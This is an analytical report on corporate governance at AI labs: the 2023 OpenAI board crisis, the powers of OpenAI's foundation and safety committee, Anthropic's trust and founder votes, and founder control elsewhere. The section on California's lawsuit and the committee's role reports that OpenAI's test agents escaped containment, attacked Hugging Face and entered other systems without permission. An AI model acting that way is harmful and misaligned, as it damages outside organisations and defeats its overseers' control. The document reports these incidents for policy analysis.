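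According to Newsday, Toner testified that Sutskever approaching her was a starting point, and that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". Sutskever said he had gathered evidence of what he saw as repeated deception. Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification, according to Quartz (2026).

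Murati and Sutskever both run competing AI companies, which gives them some reason to criticise Altman. Sutskever also has a financial reason not to, since he put his own stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, ABC7 News reported. Their evidence is not fully independent, because Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that most of the material in the memo he wrote for the outside directors had come from Murati.

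The trial did not settle whether Altman had misled the board, because the jury was never asked to decide that. The nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year deadline, and they did not rule on the merits of his claims, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

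### What a later board could expect

If the directors were right about Altman but unprepared, a better-prepared board could succeed. It would have to find a successor who wanted the job, prepare reasons it could publish on the first day, and talk to the main investor in advance. WilmerHale's criticisms support this reading. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* also argues that the directors had weeks to prepare and still acted without an explanation or a plan. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

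However, anyone the directors consulted while preparing might have told Altman. Toner defended the secrecy by saying that he would have done all he could to undermine the board if he had known. Even the people the directors did consult were unreliable allies. Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman and accepted his job, then worked to bring him back. Toner said in her deposition that Murati was waiting to see which side would win, without realising that her own choice would decide it.

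A different reading is that the board lacked adequate cause. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* goes through her examples one by one and gives this view some support. On this reading, the employees reacted reasonably to a dismissal that nobody would explain, and they would accept a dismissal for serious misconduct that the board could prove, such as hiding a failed safety test. But a board doesn't need proof of such misconduct to lose confidence in a chief executive, and two of Altman's most senior colleagues have said under oath that he was deceptive. Employees knew little of this in 2023, and because the board kept its reasons to itself, they couldn't tell whether those reasons were good.

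The most pessimistic reading is that no board could have held out against the staff and investors together. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned. If so, a later attempt to remove a chief executive would fail however good the board's evidence was, as long as employees can leave together and a company with enough computing power will hire them, and directors who believed this might never try.

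A recent case at the chipmaker Nvidia gives this reading some support. Its founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive on 11 November 2026 after press allegations about his personal relationships. On 17 November the interim chief executive said the board would not reinstate him, but it did so on 22 November. Observer's *Why Nvidia's Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026) reports that an open letter for his return had by then gathered more than 200,000 signatures, about 10,000 of them from people the organisers identified as employees.

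Nvidia has an ordinary corporate board, so OpenAI's nonprofit structure cannot be the only reason directors back down. But the comparison is limited because Nvidia's directors said they changed their minds after meeting Huang and hearing from government officials, the company's chair kept his post, and the case did not involve a product release.

The events of the first weekend at OpenAI suggest that the outcome was not inevitable. Microsoft at first backed Murati, and the employees sent their letter only after the board had failed for three days to explain its decision. The board's lack of preparation therefore explains more of the result than the other two readings do, though even a well-prepared board would have struggled once Microsoft offered to hire the staff.

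All three predictions are about removing a chief executive. Employees have much less reason to resign over the delay of a single model. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified about delayed releases at the same trial.

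## What OpenAI's foundation and safety committee can now block

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain quoted in September. On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for more data before its final review, which had also held up a model. He reported no pushback. The SSC held up individual models without any public dispute, unlike the 2023 directors, who tried to assert themselves by dismissing the chief executive.

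The SSC's present powers come largely from 20 concessions that OpenAI made in October 2025 to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. OpenAI needed them not to object to its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC). California recorded the concessions in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware recorded them in a Statement of No Objection.

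### How the foundation controls a company it mostly doesn't own

The OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26% was worth $130 billion in 2025, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion. But the foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation's board has "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors as long as the foundation holds these shares. The foundation could therefore sell most of its economic stake and still choose the company's board. Only the foundation's own directors can decide to give up the Class N shares.

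The memorandum also gives the foundation power to remove directors, but it doesn't call that power "sole", so the text doesn't rule out removal by other shareholders. A summary on the legal site Mondaq of Delaware's conditions describes the foundation's authority over both appointment and removal as exclusive. The company's certificate of incorporation should show whether the removal power is exclusive.

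The company needs the foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells material assets or, with some exceptions, creates new shares whose holders can vote on directors. Delaware's conditions address most of the same matters. The state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also secured advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

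### The rules on safety decisions

PBC directors normally balance the company's purpose against shareholders' returns, but on safety and security issues, OpenAI's certificate must require its directors to "consider only the Mission." Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called this rule the most important concession in a deal it still considered contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

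The rule bars a director from opposing a delay because a launch would raise revenue, but he may still oppose one because he thinks the release would make the world safer. Some of OpenAI's leaders think this about releases in general. Altman and Pachocki have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). A director who shares that view could approve a risky model in good faith. The rule also applies only to "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions that covers. For example, moving computing power from safety research to a product could count as a safety decision or as an ordinary business one.

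The SSC belongs to the foundation, not the company. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". It could therefore stop a release even if the model scored below every threshold in the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended release, and Altman approved it. The SSC might do this because it thought the tests were too easy, and it would not have to show that anyone had broken a rule.

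The memorandum also provides for a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could be stronger than the power to halt a release, because an approval right normally requires the company to ask first. Kolter's mention of a final review suggests that OpenAI does ask, at least for some models. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that set out the SSC's authority, so outsiders can't tell which decisions need approval, or whether the company may go ahead if the committee doesn't answer.

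The SSC's power over training and internal deployment is less certain. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and its approval right appears to extend to both. But the most severe measure listed in the memorandum is halting a release. The committee could argue that it may also stop a training run, and management could reply that the attorneys general would have listed such a costly step if they had intended it. This matters because the Hugging Face attack came out of an internal test.

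The foundation's board can reduce the SSC's authority. It must give California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, advance notice of any material change but does not need his consent.

### What Kolter's testimony establishes

Kolter's testimony shows that the SSC has affected when OpenAI released models, but the public doesn't know which models it delayed, when, for how long or why. His description could fit a two-day wait for a missing test report or a two-month wait over a dangerous ability. The committee has had its authority since at least September 2024, so either formal request could have come before the agreement with California. Neither request is likely to concern GPT-6.1 Astra, because he testified more than four months before OpenAI announced that it was withholding that model.

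The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers accept the SSC's authority, or that the committee has never asked for a delay that managers badly wanted to refuse. Kolter spoke under oath, which makes his account better evidence than a company announcement, but he was describing the work of a committee he chairs.

Less is known about the SSC's part in the events of July. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether the SSC had heard about earlier failures to contain the company's agents. In September, Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, which retells a TechCrunch report, said that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents and that OpenAI had not answered a request for his views.

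The SSC can stop a model that Altman wants to release, but it has no stated power to release one that he has withheld. The same article's claim that the SSC has the last word on releases is therefore true only of decisions to block them.

### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to OpenAI Report Card, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year. The other two, Kolter and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, serve only on the foundation's board.

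This overlap weakens the power to remove the company's directors. Altman is one of the nine, and the others would have to vote against themselves or colleagues they sit with on both boards. If a simple majority decides, Kolter and Christiano would need votes from at least four of the nine. The SSC is somewhat more separate from the company's board because both men are members, though its other members also serve on that board.

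Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum addresses this with annual training on their duties to the mission. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so the foundation's directors learn to supervise the company partly from one of its executives.

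Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. OpenAI Report Card and Not For Private Gain identified most of those in the table.

| Director | Boards | Outside role or reported business tie |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive | Both | Stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI |
| Bret Taylor, chair | Both | Runs Sierra, a company that is an OpenAI partner |
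| Adam D'Angelo | Both | Shares in Cerebras, an OpenAI supplier |
| David Vélez | Both | Runs a company that is an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Both | Runs a company that is an OpenAI customer |
| Zico Kolter | Foundation only | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Paul Christiano | Foundation only | Advises the US government on AI |

About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, an AI chipmaker in which Altman and Brockman also own shares. ArcaMax reported that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that has campaigned against the restructuring, called the executives' and directors' holdings "evidence of self-dealing" in a letter to Bonta's office. The accusation concerns purchasing rather than safety, but a director who owns part of a supplier gains when OpenAI grows, and a long delay to a flagship model could slow that growth.

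Most of the company's directors must be independent, but its board itself decides whether an outside interest could compromise a director. Altman is the only employee on the board, so Not For Private Gain accepted that OpenAI meets a narrow definition of independence.

OpenAI has said little publicly about these conflicts. In October 2025, the news outlet CalMatters asked for details of how OpenAI would protect the foundation's independence, but the company did not answer, Route Fifty reported. Earlier that year, OpenAI (2025) defended its structure more generally in a letter to Bonta, arguing that it had changed to pursue its mission against intense competition from for-profit companies.

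Not For Private Gain complained in September that OpenAI had not named a second foundation-only director, which the agreements required it to do within a year. The foundation then appointed Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, which weakens the complaint. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Christiano is a former OpenAI employee who has also criticized the company. While there, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's preferences. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studied whether a model could threaten the people who made it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He still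 advises the government but will stay out of its model evaluations and its work on OpenAI.

He also asked people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet judge the SSC that way, because its two known interventions are anonymous.

### Staff, time and information

The SSC's members are part-time directors who supervise a company with thousands of employees. In September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". His testimony suggests that the foundation's leaders may think of it mainly as a donor.

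If the SSC lacks help, the foundation can turn to the company, which must provide the staff, technology and other resources the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The foundation could presumably ask for a team of engineers to examine a model before release. These engineers would know OpenAI's systems well, but might hesitate to criticise managers they would later work for again. The foundation would get more independent advice by hiring its own experts.

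The memorandum also gives the SSC's chair, Kolter, a right to information. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever the board regularly gets, and anything else it learns about safety and security. This should prevent a repeat of 2023, when outside directors depended on chance to learn about releases, but only if management keeps the company's board informed. If a safety team's doubts never get past the chief research officer, Kolter would have to know enough to ask about them.

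### The promise to help a safer rival

In its Charter, a published statement of principles, OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and to start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. The company would then be giving up the commercial race, which is a much bigger step than delaying one model.

The memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. In September, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the commitment intact. Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that it was still committed and to explain what it had done to prepare.

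Bonta would be the most obvious person to enforce it. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and he could argue that OpenAI had abandoned principles it agreed to use. A judge would have to decide whether a rival shared OpenAI's values, cared enough about safety and was close enough to AGI. Experts disagree about all three, so a court would probably be reluctant to order OpenAI to help a competitor. The rival is not a party to the memorandum.

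The foundation could act without going to court by replacing the company's directors, but nine of the people voting would be those same directors. The company may also be able to weaken the Charter, because the memorandum doesn't include the Charter in its lists of changes that require the foundation's approval or notice to the attorney general. In practice, the commitment depends on whether OpenAI's leaders want to keep it.

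### California's lawsuit

Bonta had a formal agreement with OpenAI, but he sued under broader laws in November 2026. He had opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His unfair competition claim covers both misleading assurances about testing and agents that entered other organisations' systems without permission. His public nuisance claim is that unsafe testing endangers a considerable number of people.

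The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

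OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation. It said it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

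Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum, and the complaint's introduction doesn't mention it. The memorandum would be an awkward basis for a lawsuit over the attack. It lets the SSC halt a release but doesn't require it to, so a committee that never stopped anything would not necessarily be in breach. The mission-only rule does bind directors, but the state would have to prove that they had considered profit. The memorandum also sets no penalties. Bonta could still cite it as evidence of what OpenAI had promised.

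The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change how the company tests models would probably matter more.

Daniel Ho, who teaches technology law at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other. Those documents might show what the SSC knew. A settlement before trial could keep much of that private.

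The foundation is a defendant alongside the company. Any penalty against the foundation would presumably come from money meant for its charitable work, which gives its directors another reason to ask what went wrong.

### The annual report and a share sale

The memorandum requires the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September, a month before the first anniversary of the restructuring. The group wanted the report to cover when the SSC had used its authority, what it had heard about security incidents, and what staff it had. The memorandum doesn't require any of that, so OpenAI could meet the condition with a report mostly about grants and products.

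OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in 2027 or sooner. The memorandum doesn't mention a stock market listing, and nothing in it ends the foundation's powers after one. If the shares OpenAI sold carried no vote on directors, the foundation would still choose the board. The SSC's authority should continue too, since it comes from the foundation's board and from a contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm both points.

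The company generally needs the foundation's approval to issue shares that vote on directors, but it may authorise more Class B common shares without that approval. The exception would be unnecessary if Class B holders had no say over directors. The prospectus should show investors what these holders can vote on, including whether they can help remove a director the foundation has chosen.

The foundation must give Bonta at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a material reduction in the rights of its Class N shares. The notice is not valid until it includes all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the plan. But the memorandum does not give him a veto, so he would have to ask a court to stop the change.

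The EyesOnOpenAI coalition wants Bonta to reopen the agreement before any share sale. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a coalition member, argued in a statement from the Economic Security Project that the unresolved questions were a liability for investors as well as the public. Bonta can't end the memorandum alone, because that takes the written consent of both sides. But he agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, so evidence that it had left some out would give him grounds to challenge the deal.

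## Founder votes at Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, and what limits them

OpenAI's foundation chooses every director of the company it controls. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) fills four of the seven board seats, and the founders decide the other three with 50.1% of the shareholder vote. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic told investors this structure had no direct precedent among public companies. Neither the trust's power to appoint directors nor the founders' votes include a stated role in approving models, so both affect a release mainly through the board.

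### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial claim on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds one share | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
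| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT, which holds one share | Elects and removes the majority of directors | No |

Business partners that hold Anthropic's Class N shares can't vote on most matters. TIME reported that Amazon and Google had invested about $6 billion in Anthropic by mid-2024. If their stakes are in Class N shares, they can't vote for directors who would release models sooner.

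The purpose of Class E is less clear. The Information reported in September 2026 that employees' shares would break ties on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). The same report traced the founders' arrangement to one at the software company Palantir.

### How seven founders cast one vote

The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Each has one vote on how the LLC uses its Class F share. A majority decides most questions, though some need a larger one, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Any four founders therefore control the 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, and they could use it against Dario Amodei. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 but is not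 a member of the LLC.

This agreement binds the founders only on the Class F share. Each founder also owns roughly 240 million Class A shares, which carry about 1.6% of all votes after the share sale, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported. They can vote those shares as they like. If all seven agree, they have roughly 61% of the total, with 50.1% from the Class F share and about 11% from their Class A shares. If they split four to three, the majority still has about 56.5%.

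The founders had divided their shares fairly evenly, so without extra votes each would have had little say once the public bought shares, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The Class F share also protects them from dilution, because it always carries 50.1% of the votes, however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues.

Seven founders voting yes or no will always produce a majority unless someone abstains. But if one founder left and the other six split evenly, the Class F vote would generally follow the proportions in which Class A shareholders had voted. People other than the founders hold about 78% of Class A, so a tie would give outside investors a deciding say they don't otherwise have.

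A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying or selling too many shares, and the LLC can expel a member for "cause", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The founders would therefore keep their extra votes for about 18 months after their number falls below three.

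Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors whom the founders now choose, and the trust would still choose the majority. The board would also be split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies have often used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board at one meeting.

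### How the trust chooses directors

Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees, but the trust now appoints its own members. In July 2026 it added Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. In October it chose Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, according to UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. He joined Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The trust then had four of its intended five members.

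Shah is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Paul Christiano, another of the five, resigned before he took a US government post in 2024 and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. With so few trustees, one or two appointments can change the trust's character. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

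The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they choose may have one. A charitable fund set up by Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and Anthropic's lead independent director, expressed non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, according to Financial Express. Any gain would go to charity, but a director can still feel responsible for a charity's money, so the board isn't necessarily as independent of investors as the trust that elects it.

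The Amodeis hold two of the three seats that shareholders fill, and Anthropic had not named the third director by late September. The trust's four directors then appear to have been Hastings; Jay Kreps, who founded the data company Confluent; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee.

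Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that only independent directors may nominate board members. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior executive, on its nominating committee, according to KSL. She can therefore help choose nominees, though the trust has the final choice for its own four seats.

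CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported that the trust also advises leadership on major decisions about AI's risks and effects on society. Anthropic has said that it gives the trust advance notice of "actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business", but neither this notice nor the advisory role gives the trustees a veto. Releasing a new model that could break into well-defended computer systems might call for notice, but a routine upgrade probably would not.

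### What each group can force

Under Delaware law, a company's board directs its business. Mergers and most changes to the certificate of incorporation, a company's founding legal document, need approval from both the board and the shareholders. The table assumes that a simple majority of directors decides each question and that the three directors elected by shareholders side with the founders.

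| Action | Founders | Trust and its four directors | Outside shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the three shareholder-elected directors | Can do it alone | No vote | Can't outvote the founders |
| Choose the other four directors | No vote | The trust can do it alone | No vote |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Need one of the trust's directors | The four directors can do it alone | Can't force it |
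| Order a release or a halt through the board | Need one of the trust's directors | The four directors can do it alone | Can't force it |
| Approve a merger or an ordinary change to the certificate | Need a board majority too | Need the founders' votes too | Can't outvote the founders |

Outside shareholders have about 39% of the votes. Protos reported that Anthropic warned buyers of its Class A shares that they could not change the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

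Shareholders can still sue directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) under Delaware law if the directors neglect their duty to balance profit with the public interest. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the offering, 2% of Anthropic would be worth $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would allow many more investors to sue. They could do so whether they thought Anthropic reckless or too cautious.

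### If the trust's directors want to stop a release

If Dario Amodei wanted to release a model and the four directors elected by the trust wanted to stop it, the directors would first have to find out in time. Anthropic had promised to notify the board before a release, but it may have dropped that promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, so the most obvious way for a warning to reach them is now through the safety and risk committee.

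Anthropic's prospectus doesn't clearly specify who decides whether to release a model. The four directors could still order management to hold a model back, because the board directs the company's business under Delaware law. But without an express rule requiring the board's approval, Amodei might release it before anyone consults the directors.

If the other three directors backed Amodei, the vote to stop him would be four to three. He would then have to hold the model back or risk losing his job by the same margin. The founders couldn't help him by voting out the four directors, because only the trust can remove them. They could replace the other three, but the vote would still be four to three.

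The trust's directors have a majority of only one, so if Amodei persuaded one of them, the board would support the release by four to three. The trustees could replace that director, but Anthropic might release the model before they met. The trust had four members in October, so if it decides such matters by simple majority, they could also have split evenly and done nothing.

Anthropic's founders have power that doesn't depend on votes. Brown runs its computing, Kaplan is chief science officer, McCandlish is chief architect and Olah leads research into how models work internally. If they threatened to leave with Amodei, the directors would face much the same problem that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. The trust's directors would be safer blocking the model's release than dismissing the chief executive, at least while he was willing to obey them.

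### If investors want a release the founders oppose

Suppose a rival launches a stronger model, Anthropic's share price falls, and large investors want the company to respond with a model the founders consider unsafe. The investors can put a proposal to a shareholder meeting, but the founders can defeat it. The investors also cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes. Even if a buyer acquired every other Class A share, the founders would still outvote that buyer.

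Public benefit status would give the directors a legal defense if investors sued. Anthropic also warned investors in a draft prospectus that it might make decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times. That warning would make it hard for an investor to claim that a delay on safety grounds was unexpected.

The founders' votes would not protect them from their own board, though. The trust's four directors have a four-to-three majority, which allows them to stop a dangerous model. If the investors persuaded all four, the board could use that majority to order the release or replace Amodei. To prevent this, at least one of the four would have to side with the founders, or the trustees would have to remove one in time.

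The founders could still refuse to carry out such an order, and a board would struggle to launch a model quickly without its chief executive and most of its senior researchers. This makes it easier for the founders to hold a model back than for the trust to stop one. The founders don't need investors to cooperate, whereas the trust's directors have to give management an order and check that it obeys.

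### Whether shareholders can override the trust

In 2024, a blogger who follows AI companies' safety practices argued in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, whose terms Anthropic had not published. He noted that the trust existed to act against people with very large sums at stake, and that even well-meaning drafters could leave it without real power.

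Anthropic has never hidden that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who helped design the trust called this a "failsafe" for shareholders. They said the required majority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. They also called the trust a "modest experiment", and a company might reasonably want a way out of an experiment that failed.

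In 2024, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, said Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so their stakes would not count towards the majority needed to rewrite the trust's rules. That excluded the investors critics worried about most, but it also meant a smaller group could supply the necessary votes.

The blogger then obtained the company's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, one way to change the trust before November 2025 required a majority of the founders' voting shares and a majority of the shares sold in an early funding round, among other conditions, so outside investors could not have used it without the founders. He found the document slightly reassuring but wrote that his concerns "all still stand in some form".

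The override survived until at least June 2026, when Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. Fortune (2026) reported on a Harvard Law paper that described Anthropic as a better governance model than OpenAI, and identified the investors' power to terminate the trust by supermajority as the key difference between them. When OpenAI's investors wanted to reverse the board's decision in 2023, they had no vote and relied on pressure. A supermajority vote has the advantage of being slower and more orderly, though it could permanently end the trust's oversight.

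Under the final prospectus, the trust elects and removes a majority of directors, and neither the founders nor the public can do so through an ordinary vote. This greatly weakens AI Lab Watch's complaint that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. But changing the Class T share's powers is still subject to separate conditions, and Stokel-Walker says changing the overall structure would be very difficult and require several parties to agree.

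The exact conditions for changing the trust matter because the founders now have so many votes. Suppose a change required 75% of all votes, including those of Class F. The founders have about 61% if they agree, so they would need just over a third of everyone else's votes. Outside shareholders could never reach 75% without them. Under such a rule, the founders would be the trust's main protection against investors, but they would also be best placed to abolish it. An assessor would need to check the certificate for the actual threshold and whether Class F counts towards it.

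Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share passes to someone who isn't bound by its mission. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the certificate's provisions on public benefit. But those provisions require directors to balance several interests, so a new majority could give much more weight to profit and still comply.

There is no public record of the trust removing a director or openly opposing the founders. Outsiders can't tell whether the trust has had no reason to act or has been unwilling to, as was also the case with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) before Zico Kolter's testimony.

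### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg has much firmer control of Meta than Dario Amodei has of Anthropic. According to Meta's 2025 proxy statement, Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes but owned only about 13% of the company. He can elect or remove every director by himself. Meta's independent directors can advise him, refuse to approve something or resign, but he could replace them if they tried to stop a model he wanted to release.

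Outside shareholders have little success against Zuckerberg. For years Meta resisted activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject, The Straits Times reported. The activists might not have prevented the harm even if they had won their votes, but founder control allowed Meta to dismiss their warning.

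Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held about 52% of Alphabet's votes at the start of 2025, according to its annual report. Each had roughly half of that, so if they disagreed, other shareholders could decide the result. Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs in 2019 but stayed on the board, and together they could replace the directors Sundar Pichai answers to.

Founders without executive titles can still press for speed. In February 2025 The New York Times reported that Brin had told staff working on Gemini, Google's main AI model, in a memo that the final race to AGI was under way and that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. A memo doesn't override a safety review, but the employees who received this one knew that Brin had about a quarter of Alphabet's votes.

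At SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, Elon Musk is both chief executive and controlling shareholder. He held about 78% of the votes in the early 2020s, according to filings with US communications regulators. The xAI purchase and the later share sale will have changed that figure, so an assessor should take the current one from SpaceX's prospectus. The Straits Times noted that SpaceX's listing left power concentrated with Musk, whereas Anthropic's divided the founders' votes among seven people. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in 2023, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status by May 2024.

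Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have no body like Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation. A regulator or court could stop a release in some circumstances, and employees could refuse to work on it. But nobody inside Meta or SpaceX has both the right to overrule the founder and protection from being removed by him. At Alphabet, Page and Brin have that kind of control only if they act together.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

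DeepMind tried to gain independent oversight after selling itself to Google. As part of the sale in 2014, Google agreed to set up an ethics board but never publicly named its members. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021. They argued that one company should not control powerful AI.

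Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff that spring. According to the Journal, a council made up mostly of Google executives would instead oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. The 2023 merger with Google Brain made a separation even less likely.

DeepMind had little bargaining power. Its founders had sold their shares, so they had no votes to force Google to agree. The laboratory also depended on its parent for money and computing power, and lost more than £470 million in 2019 alone. Its researchers could threaten to leave, but Google owned the technology they had built.

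Anthropic's founders created the LTBT in 2023, while they still controlled much of the company's voting stock and new investors could choose whether to accept the terms. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic added the Class T share to its charter at the close of a funding round. A lab that seeks independent oversight only after being sold has to persuade its owner to give up control.

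Independence could have given someone outside Alphabet's management the right to refuse to release DeepMind's models. It might not have made the models safer, because a separate board could have approved the same releases, particularly if the laboratory had needed Google's money to continue.

### Whether founder control helps stop an unsafe release

Stopping a valuable model can drive away customers and depress a company's share price for months. Founders with a majority of the votes can accept those losses without fear that investors will replace them. At Meta, Zuckerberg has spent heavily against investors' wishes. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter Capital urged the company to limit its spending on virtual worlds to $5 billion a year. Zuckerberg cut thousands of jobs over the next few months, but the division responsible still lost about $16 billion in 2023. A founder who cared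 as much about a safety problem could presumably accept a long delay.

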